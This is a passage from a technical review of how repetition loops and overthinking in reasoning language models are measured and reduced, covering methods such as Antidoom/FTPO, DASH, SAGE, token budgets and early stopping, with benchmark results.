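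The first step is to provoke loops by running the model at a low temperature on a mix of prompts chosen for this purpose. A program then searches the responses for a passage that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters, and marks the first token of the first repeat as the rejected token. For example, if the model writes "So I need the remainder when 17 is divided by 7" and then repeats it five more times, the rejected token is the "So" that starts the second occurrence. The program leaves the first occurrence alone because it may be reasonable.

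Next, the program collects other tokens to which the model gave a high probability at that position, such as "Dividing" or "Since". It removes very short tokens and those without letters or digits, and keeps up to 20 of the rest as chosen tokens. Each training example consists of the text up to the repeat, the rejected token and the chosen tokens. For an early checkpoint of LFM2.5-2.6B, collecting 20,000 examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one or two hours on a single GPU.

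The most common loop-starting tokens in that checkpoint were "the" (11.4%), "So" (4.5%), "Alternatively" (3.2%), "Wait" (2.6%) and "But" (2.5%). The developers reduce the share of the most common tokens before training, because suppressing them too strongly harms reasoning. Banning "Wait" and "Alternatively" would probably prevent few loops, since they started only about 6% of them.

### Training a single position

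The training method, final-token preference optimization (FTPO), comes from earlier work on clichés. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, developed it to stop models overusing phrases such as "voice barely above a whisper". Its main term compares the score s(c) of each chosen token c with the score s(r) of the rejected token r:

> lead: Δ(c) = s(c) − s(r)
>
> preference loss = Σ w(c) × log(1 + e^(m − Δ(c))) / Σ w(c)

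The sums run over the chosen tokens, and m is the target lead, normally 2. The weight w(c) is (m − Δ(c)) / m, limited to between 0 and 1. The table shows how the loss applies to one chosen token as it overtakes the rejected one.

| Lead over the rejected token | Weight | Loss before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 4.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.69 |

At a lead of 2, the alternative's weight is zero, so it no longer affects the preference loss. That lead makes the alternative about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token when the temperature is 1.

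Two further terms keep the model close to its original state, in which token j had the score s₀(j):

> target term = average of max(|s(j) − s₀(j)| − t, 0)² over the chosen and rejected tokens
>
> non-target term = average of (s(j) − s₀(j))² over all other tokens

The total loss is the preference loss plus these terms, each multiplied by its own constant. The scores of the chosen and rejected tokens can change by up to t without penalty, while any change in another token's score adds to the loss. Paech and colleagues use raw scores because probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. A penalty on changes in probability would therefore also affect the scores of unrelated tokens.

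Ordinary preference training, usually direct preference optimization (DPO), works with probabilities:

> DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

Here p₀ is the probability before training, β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. DPO normally compares whole responses, so it discourages any good reasoning that came before the loop, as a single deduction at the end of a rollout does. FTPO avoids this by training only at the token where the repeat begins. DPO also never stops pushing the chosen response further ahead of the rejected one, although the push weakens as the gap grows.

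To compare the two methods, Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with each on the same single-token examples, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned phrases. The table gives the range of results across the three lists. GPT-5 scored the writing quality.

| | Reduction in banned phrases | Writing quality | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 67.8 | 88.8% |
| FTPO | 83% to 92% | 67.3 to 68.9 | 87.6% to 88.9% |
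| DPO | 81% to 82% | 54.6 to 63.0 | 84.7% to 86.4% |

A higher β prevented most of DPO's damage but also made DPO less effective at removing the phrases. This comparison used overused phrases in fiction, so it supports the design of FTPO but does not show that DPO would be worse at removing loops. In LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, the stage that used DPO on whole responses reduced looping by more than two thirds.

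### Scores after the loops are gone

Liquid AI reports that Antidoom reduced the loop rate of the early LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint from 10.2% to 1.4% on hard mathematics and programming prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, the rate under greedy decoding fell from 22.9% to 1%. Benchmark scores rose for both models, with larger gains for Qwen3.5-4B.

The gain from training depended on temperature. Before training, the LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint scored higher as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. After training, it did best with nearly greedy decoding, and its scores dropped at a temperature of 1. Qwen3.5-4B followed the same pattern. Liquid AI concludes that higher temperatures may have seemed to help reasoning models explore when their main effect was to prevent loops. This agrees with the calculation by Pipis and colleagues, in which a higher temperature ended a loop without making the model better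 at choosing the correct step.

Liquid AI attributes the higher scores entirely to the reduction in looping, because the training examples contain no new mathematics or programming. This is the most natural explanation, but the company did not run a control. Training on the same number of positions from traces that didn't loop would show whether the adjustment also helped in some other way.

Liquid AI released LFM2.5-2.6B in August. Its *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026) lists four post-training stages, none of which is Antidoom, and the sample code still uses a mild decoding penalty. The 1.4% rate is for the early checkpoint and may not apply to the released model.

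### Too much training and repeated rounds

Liquid AI stops training when the chosen tokens are more probable than the rejected ones in 35% of the training examples. Stopping there typically reduced loop rates from 20% to 30% down to 1% or 2%. Training for longer removed more of the rejected tokens but tended to make the model worse, often with new loops.

This is probably because training raises the probability of the same few dozen alternative tokens in thousands of contexts. The two terms that protect the model act only at the positions in the training set, so they can't prevent a promoted token from becoming too likely elsewhere. For example, when Paech and colleagues effectively disabled the cut-off at a lead of 2, the model's writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 and its output degenerated into single repeated words.

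Even well-judged training can leave loops that start elsewhere. Once the model stops writing "So" at one position, it may continue with another token and begin to loop a few sentences later. The training set can't include that later loop because the original model never reached it. Liquid AI therefore recommends collecting new loops from the trained model and running another round of training.

An independent test raises some doubt about how much the rounds contribute. *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, a Hugging Face model page by jiguack, compares training Qwen3.5-9B on 5,361 examples in three successive stages with training it on the same examples in a single run. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the single run matched the three stages on accuracy and loop rate, provided it ran for long enough. But because both versions used the same examples, the test can't show whether collecting new loops between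 rounds would help.

### Independent tests

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, from the company EdgeRunner AI, contains the most careful outside test of Antidoom, comparing it with the researchers' own edits to individual neurons. They collected 20,000 examples from Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the 10,777 left after filtering, and tested the trained model on 400 other prompts from the mix Liquid AI uses to provoke loops. Decoding was nearly greedy, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. The loop counts in the table come from Antidoom's own detector.

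| | Responses that looped | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 181 of 400 | 88.2% |
| Antidoom, stopped early | 0 of 400 | 89.8% |
| Antidoom, no early stop | 26 of 400 | 15.4% |

The test confirms that the training greatly reduces loops and that overtraining is a danger. When training was not stopped early, ten responses that had not looped before did so, and scores fell sharply on six of the seven benchmarks.

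Stopping a loop did not always produce an answer. Of the 181 responses that had looped, 68 now ended naturally and 113 still ran to the 4,000-token limit. Over all 400 prompts, the number that ended naturally rose from 95 to 189, so more than half remained unfinished. Some of these unfinished traces may have been making progress, since 4,000 tokens is short for a reasoning model. Others may have been repeating the same reasoning in new words, which the detector would miss.

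jiguack allowed much longer traces. On 153 problems from MATH-500 with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the three-stage version had these results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.5% | 86.9% |
| Traces with a detected loop | 57.5% | 34.0% |
| Average length | 15,671 tokens | 8,401 tokens |

This is strong evidence that the method can raise accuracy as well as reduce loops. The 14-point gain is more than twice the difference of about 6 points that jiguack found between two identical training runs. However, the evidence comes from one user's tests on a compressed version of the model. An earlier set of results was unreliable because 70% of the test problems had also been used to create training examples, so jiguack withdrew it and repeated the measurements on problems that had not been used that way.

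After training, loops still appeared in 34% of traces, but only 8.5% of traces reached the limit. Most of the remaining loops must have ended by themselves, so a loop rate can greatly overstate how often a model fails to answer.

A decoding penalty reduced loops more than training did but raised accuracy less. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the penalty lowered the untrained model's loop rate from 48.4% to 12.4% and raised its accuracy from 55.6% to 63.4%. Two versions of the trained model looped more, at 20% and 27%, yet both scored 68.0%. The penalty corrected the answers to 21 problems and made 10 correct answers wrong, while training corrected 26 and made 5 wrong.

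jiguack also tried forcing an answer from the untrained model. In a test on 49 AIME problems, a program closed any trace that reached the limit and wrote the opening of a final answer for the model to complete. This rescued 8 of the 22 traces that had failed to finish, and spoiled none of the answers that were already right. Liquid AI describes loops as preventing models from reaching answers they could already produce. That seems true of some traces, but in the other 14 the model evidently did not have the answer yet.

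### Results on smaller and larger models

The method needs enough loops to learn from. When the EdgeRunner researchers applied it to Gemma 4 E4B, a model for phones and laptops, they obtained only 2,080 training examples. The model looped in 18 of 96 test responses both before and after training, with four loops fixed and four new ones.

The damage can be greater in very small models. In *Anti-DEGR ToolKit*, Quazim0t0 describes a hobbyist's tests on models with 86 million parameters, which are too small for serious reasoning. The table shows what happened to one of them as the terms that hold the scores in place became weaker. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so higher is worse.

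| Strength of the protective terms | Loop rate | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 64% | – |
| 3.0 | 52% | −0.1% |
| 1.0 | 24% | +5.8% |
| 0.4 | 10% | +15.4% |

At the weakest setting, the model also stopped reusing relevant information from its context. A different decoding method removed the loops without training, so Quazim0t0 recommends handling most loops during decoding.

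*Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning left them prone to repetition loops, and a short round of FTPO reduced the average loop rate from 13.8% to 1.2%. So the method was useful to another developer, at sizes well beyond those Liquid AI tested. But the average doesn't show how often the largest model looped, and FTPO could have had little effect on it.

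### Loops in changing words

Antidoom's detector counts only repeated text, so its loop rates don't cover re-examination worded differently each time. It also misses some textual loops. The EdgeRunner researchers had people label 81 outputs without seeing the detectors' results. They found repetition in 44, of which Antidoom's detector identified 26, with one false alarm. It missed 12 lists that had degenerated into one repeated answer and six outputs that repeated long blocks of text. Most of these outputs came from prompts that ask for long lists, so the detector may do better on mathematics.

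Quazim0t0 had the same problem with near-copies, such as a sentence about substitutes for carrots that the model repeated with potatoes instead. The detector found no loops in outputs that the developer said a person would still call repetitive.

Antidoom may also act too late. If ideas start to repeat before words do, as Duan and colleagues found in a few traces, the model may already be stuck by the time the first verbatim repeat begins, which is where Antidoom trains it to choose a different word. The model may then move on to a new idea or restate the old one in different words.

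*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* shows that this can happen when an intervention suppresses only repeated text. The researchers switched off 1,062 neurons in Gemma 4 31B. They then ran the original and edited models 48 times each on prompts for long factual lists, with limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens.

| Outcome | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in a textual loop | 26 | 12 |
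| Reached the limit without a textual loop | 6 | 26 |
| Ended naturally | 16 | 10 |

Textual loops fell by more than half, but fewer responses finished. In the middle group, the model kept correcting itself in different words, writing things like "I must be hallucinating" and "Let me start over". The researchers suspect that it lacked the facts it was trying to recall, which reducing repetition could not supply. Antidoom works differently, and nobody has counted semantic loops before and after it is applied. Still, this result shows why a fall in the loop rate should be reported with the number of finished answers.

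The training objective requires only a position, a token to avoid and some better alternatives, so the loops don't have to be verbatim. jiguack therefore added examples where the model jumped back to earlier reasoning or began to recheck its own result. Before training, the model had found the correct answer to 18 of the 153 problems but then kept rechecking until it reached the 32,000-token limit. In one case it went through a 228-word cycle 71 times. These cycles were much longer than ordinary textual loops but still regular enough for a program to find.

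Liquid AI trained LFM2.5-8B-A1B with a small reward penalty for excessive use of restart words such as "Wait". Because this penalty doesn't depend on repeated passages, it could discourage some semantic loops, but it could also discourage useful corrections. A model could also avoid the penalty by starting rechecks with a different word. The company gave no loop rate for this model.

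## Nemotron-4B and Qwen3-8B: teaching a model when to stop

Antidoom trains a model at the token where a passage begins to repeat. Another approach is to end the reasoning once it has stopped being useful, either by training the model to stop or by having a program stop it. In principle this could handle semantic loops as well as textual ones, because it doesn't require detecting the repetition. The difficulty is telling whether a long trace is stuck or about to reach the answer.

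### Short successes and long failures

In July 2026, *Know When to Stop* reported that Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia, was 88% accurate on hard problems when its responses finished in under 2,000 tokens, but 0.6% accurate when they ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens.

This doesn't show that stopping at 2,000 tokens would have made the long responses correct. Suppose a model can solve half of a set of problems quickly and can't solve the other half at all. Its short responses will be right and its long ones wrong, but stopping the long ones early would only produce wrong answers sooner. Responses that hit the token limit also normally score zero automatically, so part of the difference comes from the scoring.

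Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, found a similar split in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. They gave it 200 AIME problems under greedy decoding. It finished its reasoning on 56.5% of them and got 96.5% of those right. On the rest, it was still reasoning at 10,000 tokens and got 11.5% of those right. A problem's position in the exam, which roughly tracks difficulty, explained less than 19% of the variation in whether the model finished. But position doesn't always match how hard a problem is for a given model, so difficulty may matter more than that figure suggests.

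Oladri and colleagues conclude that more tokens would not rescue the unfinished traces, though they did not try more than 10,000. For a newer model, that conclusion would have been badly wrong. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 with increasing token limits:

| Token limit | Traces cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
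| 4,000 | 100% | 0.3% |
| 8,000 | 95% | 9.2% |
| 16,000 | 67% | 34.2% |
| 32,000 | 33% | 65.4% |
| 64,000 | 7% | 78.8% |

At 16,000 tokens, two thirds of the traces looked like failures, yet most of them later finished, usually with the right answer.

### Dividing a trace at its answers

Some long traces do contain the answer early on. *Know When to Stop* prints two such traces from Nemotron-4B, including one on the digits problem where OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck. Nemotron-4B found the correct answer, 279, several times, but kept verifying it until it reached the token limit and never gave a final answer.

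The paper's training method, DASH, uses such intermediate answers to divide up the credit for a rollout. Because its credit is uniform, GRPO penalizes every token of a rollout that finds the right answer and then abandons it. DASH searches the trace for phrases such as "the answer is" and for boxed results, and compares each stated answer with the known solution. Each stated answer ends one segment and begins the next. If A is the rollout's GRPO advantage, the tokens in a segment receive:

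> segment ending in a right answer: +|A| × d
>
> segment ending in a wrong answer: −|A| × w

The factor d starts at 1 and shrinks each time the model reconfirms a right answer, down to a fixed minimum. The factor w rises from 1 to 3 over the segment, so the penalty grows as the model continues towards a wrong answer. The text before the first stated answer counts as neutral. It keeps its normal advantage if the rollout succeeds, gets a weak positive one if the model found the right answer and then lost it, and has no effect on training if the model never found it.

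Suppose a model works out that 360 has 24 divisors, confirms this twice, and then changes its answer to 25. If A is −1 and d halves with each confirmation, the advantages are:

| Part of the trace | GRPO | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first answer, 24 | −1 | +0.1 |
| First recheck, still 24 | −1 | +1 |
| Second recheck, still 24 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Change to 25 | −1 | −1, falling to −3 |

DASH therefore protects the good reasoning and penalizes the step that ruined it. But it gives the first recheck ten times as much credit as the reasoning that found the answer. According to the paper, the text that first reaches a right answer gets full credit, but under the paper's formulas that text is neutral.

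The formulas also handle endless loops poorly. If a model keeps restating the correct answer, 24, until it reaches the token limit, every segment earns some credit even though the rollout failed. If a loop never states an answer, the whole trace is neutral and has no effect on training. The program may handle truncated rollouts differently in practice, and successful rollouts still teach the model to finish. After training, Nemotron-4B checked 279 once and gave it as its answer.

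The table shows accuracy in per cent. The average also includes two other mathematics benchmarks. DR-GRPO is GRPO without two of its averaging steps, one of which weakens the penalty on long failures.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.65 |
| GRPO | 61.8 | 45.4 | 56.95 |
| DR-GRPO | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.13 |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.45 |

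DASH raised the average by 1.3 points but lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2.8 points, although the paper's conclusion reports that it had the best accuracy on that test. Responses were almost exactly as long as with DR-GRPO alone, but the model abandoned an approach 41% less often and pointed out contradictions 13% more often.

### Signals of a semantic loop

Those last two figures come from six signals that the researchers used to describe the traces, but not in training. Each signal is a simple text search or count. None compares meanings, but some could still respond to a semantic loop.

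| Signal | What the program measures | Response to a semantic loop |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 5-grams shared by separate passages of 200 tokens | Little, if the wording changes |
| Hedging | Words such as "wait" and "hmm" | Rises, as it does in useful checking |
| Abandonment | Phrases such as "alternatively" and "dead end" | Rises if the model keeps changing approach |
| Contradiction | Phrases such as "this is impossible" | Rises if each round ends in a contradiction |
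| Recomputation | Numbers that occur at least three times in calculations | Rises if the same result keeps coming back |
| Length outlier | Length compared with other attempts at the problem | Rises if few of the attempts loop |

Recomputation is the most promising signal for mathematics. Among AIME 2024 traces of similar length, wrong traces recomputed the same numbers 1.5 to 3 times as often as correct ones, except among the longest traces. This signal would probably have caught OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly deriving 18 in the digits problem. It would have missed the same model's loop about alphabetical order, which involved almost no calculation, and it could wrongly flag a long solution that needs the same number many times.

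The length signal doesn't depend on wording, but it fails when looping is common. It flags any response more than two standard deviations longer than the group average. If four or more attempts in a group of 16 run to the limit, none of them can be that far above the average.

Contradictions are an ambiguous sign of overthinking, because the model trained with DASH reported more of them and was more accurate overall. In one geometry problem, it reported four impossibilities, corrected its misunderstanding and solved the problem. The model trained with GRPO reported none and tried one substitution after another until it was cut off. A program that stopped traces at repeated contradictions would have stopped the trace that led to the solution.

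In *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) train on a cruder signal, the number of segments in a trace. They split each trace at certain keywords and penalize rollouts that have more segments, especially short ones, than others in the group. This would penalize a semantic loop of many brief second thoughts however the model worded it, but it would also penalize a productive search through many cases. On the hardest of their three benchmarks, adding the penalty to GRPO shortened a 14-billion-parameter model's responses by 8% and lowered its accuracy from 45.4% to 43.8%.

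### SAGE: searching for shorter traces

Training can also encourage a model to stop by showing it good traces that end early. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that models already assign high probability to short, correct traces, but that ordinary sampling tends to miss them. Sampling picks one token at a time, so a model that has finished a solution may still write "Wait" because that word happened to be sampled.

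Their method, SAGE, follows several traces at once. In the version they use for training, it keeps two partial traces and samples four possible next steps for each. When a step closes the reasoning, SAGE accepts that trace as complete. It ranks the unfinished traces by the average log-probability of their tokens and continues with the best two:

> Φ = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i, and k is the number of tokens so far.

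Sampling eight steps at a time is enough to make an early ending more likely. If each step has a 5% chance of closing the reasoning, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the eight will. How the search ranks traces also affects the results. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a token-by-token version of the search scored 92% with responses of 2,609 tokens, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens for ordinary sampling. When the search ranked traces only by their latest token, responses shortened to 2,129 tokens and accuracy fell to 79%.

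This shows that traces with a high average probability are often both short and correct. It does not by itself show that the model "knows" it has finished. SAGE could also rank a textual loop above a new idea if no other branch finishes first. Once a model is repeating itself word for word, the probability of each token is close to 1, so every repeat raises the average.

SAGE-GRPO builds the search into training. In each group of eight rollouts, two come from SAGE and six from ordinary sampling. The reward doesn't mention length, but the SAGE rollouts are shorter and more often correct, so training moves the model towards them. SAGE-GSPO does the same with GSPO, a related algorithm. The trained model then uses ordinary sampling, without the search. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

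| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2%, 15,920 tokens | 67.3%, 18,342 tokens | 46.6%, 11,707 tokens |
| GRPO | 72.8%, 10,573 tokens | 66.6%, 13,981 tokens | 45.1%, 7,512 tokens |
| SAGE-GRPO | 73.5%, 8,975 tokens | 66.6%, 10,052 tokens | 45.4%, 5,972 tokens |
| SAGE-GSPO | 73.7%, 8,547 tokens | 66.0%, 9,183 tokens | 46.7%, 5,436 tokens |

On AIME 2025, SAGE-GSPO halved response length and lowered the score by 1.3 points, while SAGE-GRPO shortened responses by 45% and lowered the score by 0.7 points. Both drops are small for a test of 30 problems. But ordinary GRPO accounts for about half of the reduction in length, and the averages don't show how much of the rest came from traces that used to run to the token limit.

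### Losing a correct answer

Extra reasoning can waste tokens and also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off after every line and forced the model to answer from what it had written so far. They call it harmful overthinking when a partial trace gives the right answer but the full trace gives a wrong one. They mainly tested models that reason about images as well as text.

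Stopping each trace at the first point where it gave the right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, and by up to 21% according to the paper's abstract. It would also have raised accuracy on text-only questions. On GPQA, Qwen3's score would have risen by about 22 points to 77.9%, and on AIME 2025 by about 33 points to 91.7%.

No real system could achieve this, because finding the stopping point requires the answer key. The method also counts a question as solved if the model gives the right answer at any point. Qwen3 wrote about 125 lines per GPQA question, and each question has four options, so a model that wavered between them would often give the right one by chance. Luck can't be the whole explanation, since the researchers found more harmful overthinking on questions without answer options, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

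Caldarella and colleagues tried a rule that a real system could use. They stopped a trace once its forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of lines, and this lowered accuracy.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 66.5% | 17.2 lines |
| Same answer for 5 lines | 64.3% | 8.9 lines |
| Same answer for 2 lines | 63.2% | 5.1 lines |

A stable answer can still be wrong, and stopping then removes the chance to correct it. The paper also reports that early stopping raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to as much as 18.4%. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions, because adding those rates to the accuracy figures would imply that the shortened traces contained a right answer more often than the full ones.

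Making models continue reasoning provides better evidence that extra reasoning can itself cause errors. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) did this with models distilled from R1 and found that accuracy fell in almost all cases. In one example, a model that had already given the correct answer was made to continue, reopened parts of the problem it had settled, and ended with a wrong answer.

### Token budgets and forced answers

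The simplest way to intervene during generation is to set a hard token budget and then force an answer, as jiguack did in a test on AIME problems. This guarantees that the reasoning ends, but it doesn't always produce a usable answer. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that sometimes kept correcting itself after the prompt for a final answer, until it was cut off mid-sentence.

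Forcing an answer helps less when a problem needs more reasoning. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that, with a budget of 4,000 tokens, forcing Qwen3.5-4B to answer raised its accuracy by 56 points on GPQA but only 9 points on AIME, where the model could reach 78.8% with 64,000 tokens. On hard mathematics, forcing an answer therefore recovers only a small part of the accuracy lost to a tight budget.

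It also depends on how often the model would have finished on its own. *ThinkBit* (2026) forced answers from Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 under greedy decoding, at full precision and after two kinds of heavy compression, which make the model smaller but less accurate. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Version | Forced at 1,000 tokens | Forced at 4,000 | Forced at 16,000 | Limit of 32,000, not forced |
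|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74.2 | 82.4 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| Compressed (Q2_K) | 41.4 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 27.8 |
| Compressed (UD-IQ2_M) | 28.2 | 27.8 | 24.8 | 14.2 |

The full-precision model lost 16 points when forced to answer after 1,000 tokens. The compressed versions did much better with that cutoff than without it, because without it they often failed to finish. Longer budgets hardly helped them, so most of their additional reasoning was useless. Larger models also lose accuracy under tight budgets. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found substantial drops in six recent models, though the drops were smaller in models that normally wrote shorter traces.

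Training a model under a token limit can make it less accurate even after the limit is raised. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on mathematics problems, giving no reward to rollouts that reached 4,000 tokens without an answer. On AIME, the trained model beat the original by 35 points at that limit. At 64,000 tokens it was 30 points worse, because it wrote about 5,000 tokens on average instead of 27,000. Making it continue by replacing its answer with "Wait" did not help.

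The damage depends on the model and the training problems. The Skywork developers saw no comparable loss after training a different model with a limit of 8,000 tokens. With the same limit, Qwen3.5-4B scored 22 points below the original model at 64,000 tokens after training on hard problems, but only 7 points below after training on GSM8K, whose problems need much less reasoning. Forcing an answer from truncated rollouts during training prevented most of the damage but also removed most of the gain at the training limit.

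### Cutting a trace when it repeats itself

A fixed budget limits useful and useless reasoning alike. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) instead stops a trace when it seems to be repeating itself. The method splits the trace at blank lines and compares the chunks by meaning, as Fan and colleagues did with steps. A chunk is labelled "word salad" if its similarity to an earlier one is at least 0.99.

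Comparing every pair of chunks would be too slow during generation, so Xie and colleagues use these labels to train a linear classifier on the model's hidden state at the end of each chunk, much as Duan and colleagues did for their early alarm. When the classifier flags two chunks in a row, a program cuts the trace there and adds a prompt to finish the answer within a fixed number of tokens. The table shows the effect on AIME 2025 for three models distilled from R1, at a temperature of 0.6.

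| Model | Normal generation | With cutting and prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 21.67%, 16,462 tokens | 21.67%, 13,591 tokens |
| Qwen 7B | 37.92%, 15,305 tokens | 36.25%, 12,239 tokens |
| Llama 8B | 28.75%, 14,358 tokens | 29.16%, 13,768 tokens |

The method lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points, but it shortened responses only slightly. Under greedy decoding, however, where textual loops are more common, it shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's GPQA responses by more than half and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points.

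Xie and colleagues write that a model in this state is unlikely to escape by itself. Their measurements support this for greedy decoding, where 82% of the 7-billion-parameter model's chunks after the cutting point on AIME 2025 were word salad. At a temperature of 0.6 the share was 14%, so the model had usually moved on. Cutting the trace without the extra prompt reduced accuracy from 37.92% to 29.17%, which suggests the method often interrupts reasoning that would have succeeded. The prompt recovers most of this loss by letting the model continue for a while, but some traces then start to loop again.

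A similarity threshold of 0.99 finds near-copies, such as a sentence with one number changed, but few real paraphrases. The classifier might also have learned to recognize semantic loops, but the tests don't show whether it did.

### Closing the reasoning at a fixed length

Nous Research, a developer of open models, trained its 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4 model to stop reasoning without an outside program. Before this training, the model filled its context window of 40,960 tokens on 60% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, although it had learned from traces of at most 16,000 tokens. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers had the model generate long traces, inserted the end-of-reasoning marker at 30,000 tokens, and fine-tuned the model on the result. From these examples, the model learned to produce only that marker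 and the token that ends the output, not the long reasoning before them.

On four benchmarks, the share of unfinished traces fell from 18–60% to 0.2% or less. An earlier version closed the reasoning at 20,000 tokens. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of both versions and of the earlier experiment's control, which received extra training on ordinary examples instead.

| Benchmark | Before | Closed at 30,000 | Closed at 20,000 | Control |
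|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 35.4 | 56.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 48.7 | 46.8 | 27.3 | 44.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.4 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 52.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 46.0 |

Closing the reasoning at 30,000 tokens lowered the score on AIME 2025 by about 2 points and did not lower it on AIME 2024, but closing at 20,000 lowered both scores by about 20 points. Either many correct solutions needed more than 20,000 tokens, or the model learned to stop sooner than intended. The large gain on LiveCodeBench probably isn't due to the stopping point, because the control improved even more.

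When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the whole of each truncated trace, unfinished traces became more common on three of the four benchmarks, including GPQA, where they rose from 18.2% to 49.6%. Many of the training traces contained loops, and Teknium and colleagues suspect that the model learned to write text that leads to more reasoning, such as a run of sentences beginning with "Alternatively".

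Training only on the closing marker avoids this, but the researchers say the model learns a form of counting. It doesn't have to detect that its reasoning has stopped making progress, so a loop that begins after 2,000 tokens could continue for another 28,000 before it stops.
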